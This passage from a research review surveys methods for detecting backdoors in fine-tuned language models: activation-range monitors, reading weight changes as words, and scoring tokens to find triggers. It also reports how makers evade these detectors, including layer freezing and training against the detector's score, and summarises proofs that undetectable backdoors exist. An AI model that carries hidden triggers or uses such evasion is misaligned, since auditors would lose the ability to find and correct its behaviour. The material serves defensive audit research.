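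If n similar conversations arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so 256,000 conversations would keep the false alarm rate to about 1 percent or less.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine groups of backdoored models, trained with LoRA, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In eight of the groups, the monitor flagged 93 to 100 percent of the answers to prompts with a trigger. In the remaining group it flagged 67 percent, which they attribute to trigger words that were also common in the ordinary conversations. The results were much better when they repeated the experiment with different words. The false alarm rate stayed below 1 percent throughout.

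The monitor can detect a behaviour only when it occurs, so it warns the user at the first use of a trigger. If triggers appear in the conversations used to set the normal ranges, the monitor may also miss later triggers.

To audit models in advance, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had a language model describe the conversations with the most extreme cosines on each direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the OLMo and Llama models. In a separate test, Qwen also used emoji most often, in 50 percent of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26 percent for OLMo and 6 percent for Llama. The audit thus found an undocumented habit without anyone looking for it. But it can also miss things. None of the directions reflected political content, although it made up 2 to 4 percent of OLMo's fine-tuning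 data.

### Reading words from the weights

Researchers can also translate the directions into words without an input that activates them. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, gave Qwen3.5 4B five backdoors, including one that made it bring up whales. They took the four strongest output directions of each writing matrix and used an average Jacobian, estimated on the base model, to predict which words each direction would make more likely. Combining the layers gave a ranking of 72,558 words, and in 11 of 12 tests a word that described the hidden behaviour was among the first ten.

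They also trained the control models that the adapter studies lacked, using the same prompts with ordinary answers. For four of the backdoors, no method ranked the telltale words high in the control. The fifth backdoor made the model answer harmful requests containing the trigger. For the LoRA version of that model, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as high in the control, which refused every time, as in the backdoored model. The weights therefore showed that training had changed refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off.

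These conditions favoured detection, since the backdoor accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the training examples. In an adapter trained mostly for its declared effect, the hidden behaviour might not show up in the four strongest directions.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searches for the trigger instead of the behaviour. For each token in the vocabulary, the method takes the input x that the token produces at a given matrix in the base model, then computes the length of ΔWx. A token that the model learned to detect during fine-tuning should give an unusually large length.

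This comparison fails on its own because fine-tuning amplifies many of the same directions whatever the training data. The vocabulary rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's result lies above its average in a few clean fine-tunes. The highest-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models tested, from two families. The models had fewer than 500 million parameters, and the trigger appeared in one eighth of the training examples.

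Differences in training also caused false alarms when Khilar used the score to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all. The score flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each delta to a typical size removed both false alarms.

The weights that reveal a backdoor may not be the ones that produce it. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97 percent of the time. Lelle found that the matrices feeding the MLP's neurons had changed most, but the backdoor depended more on the matrices that produce the MLP's output. Replacing the output of those matrices with a clean adapter's output in just four layers cut the trigger's success rate from 73 to 3 percent. An auditor who finds suspicious weights therefore can't assume that deleting them will remove the behaviour.

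### Makers who know the detector

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that an adapter's maker does not know about their detector, and they leave makers who adjust to it as an open problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested some changes that such a maker might try. The table shows the rank of the highest-ranked whale word under three methods: reading the weights, reading the average difference in hidden states on ordinary text, and comparing which next tokens the two models favour.

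| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights | Hidden states | Next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Neurons put in a different order | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read the hidden state trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

No method withstood every change, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds. The second row is something of a worst case, because the training penalised exactly the words the test checked for.

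Reordering a model's neurons doesn't change what the model computes, just as R doesn't change what an adapter computes. But reordering changes whole matrices, so the delta no longer has low rank. A low-rank adapter for an unmodified base model therefore can't hide a behaviour this way. The adapter can leave the writing matrices untouched, but the auditor would see that from the file and could examine the input directions instead.

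Khilar tested the detector against makers who restricted which layers they trained or who trained directly against it. The detector still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models when makers froze the first six layers. It failed on all 16 models tested when they froze the first 13 layers and then filled them with unrelated changes. It also failed when they used its score as a training penalty, and in those models the trigger worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

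In all eight models trained against the score, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined. It dropped from first place only when the method combined those places into a single answer. Reporting the top candidate from each place would have found the trigger, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause in clean models.

### The theoretical limit on detection

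*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that the maker of certain simple networks built on random features can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that a cryptographic problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this kind of result to language models, but its cryptographic technique is far too inefficient for practical use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that backdoors in some deep networks can be undetectable even to an auditor with unlimited computing power.

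Khilar points out that these proofs assume the maker can construct the weights directly. Most of the adapters and models in the detection studies instead learned their backdoors from training examples. For backdoors learned this way, Khilar cites Kaneko's 2026 argument that training can install only triggers simple enough to learn from examples, and that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct those triggers.
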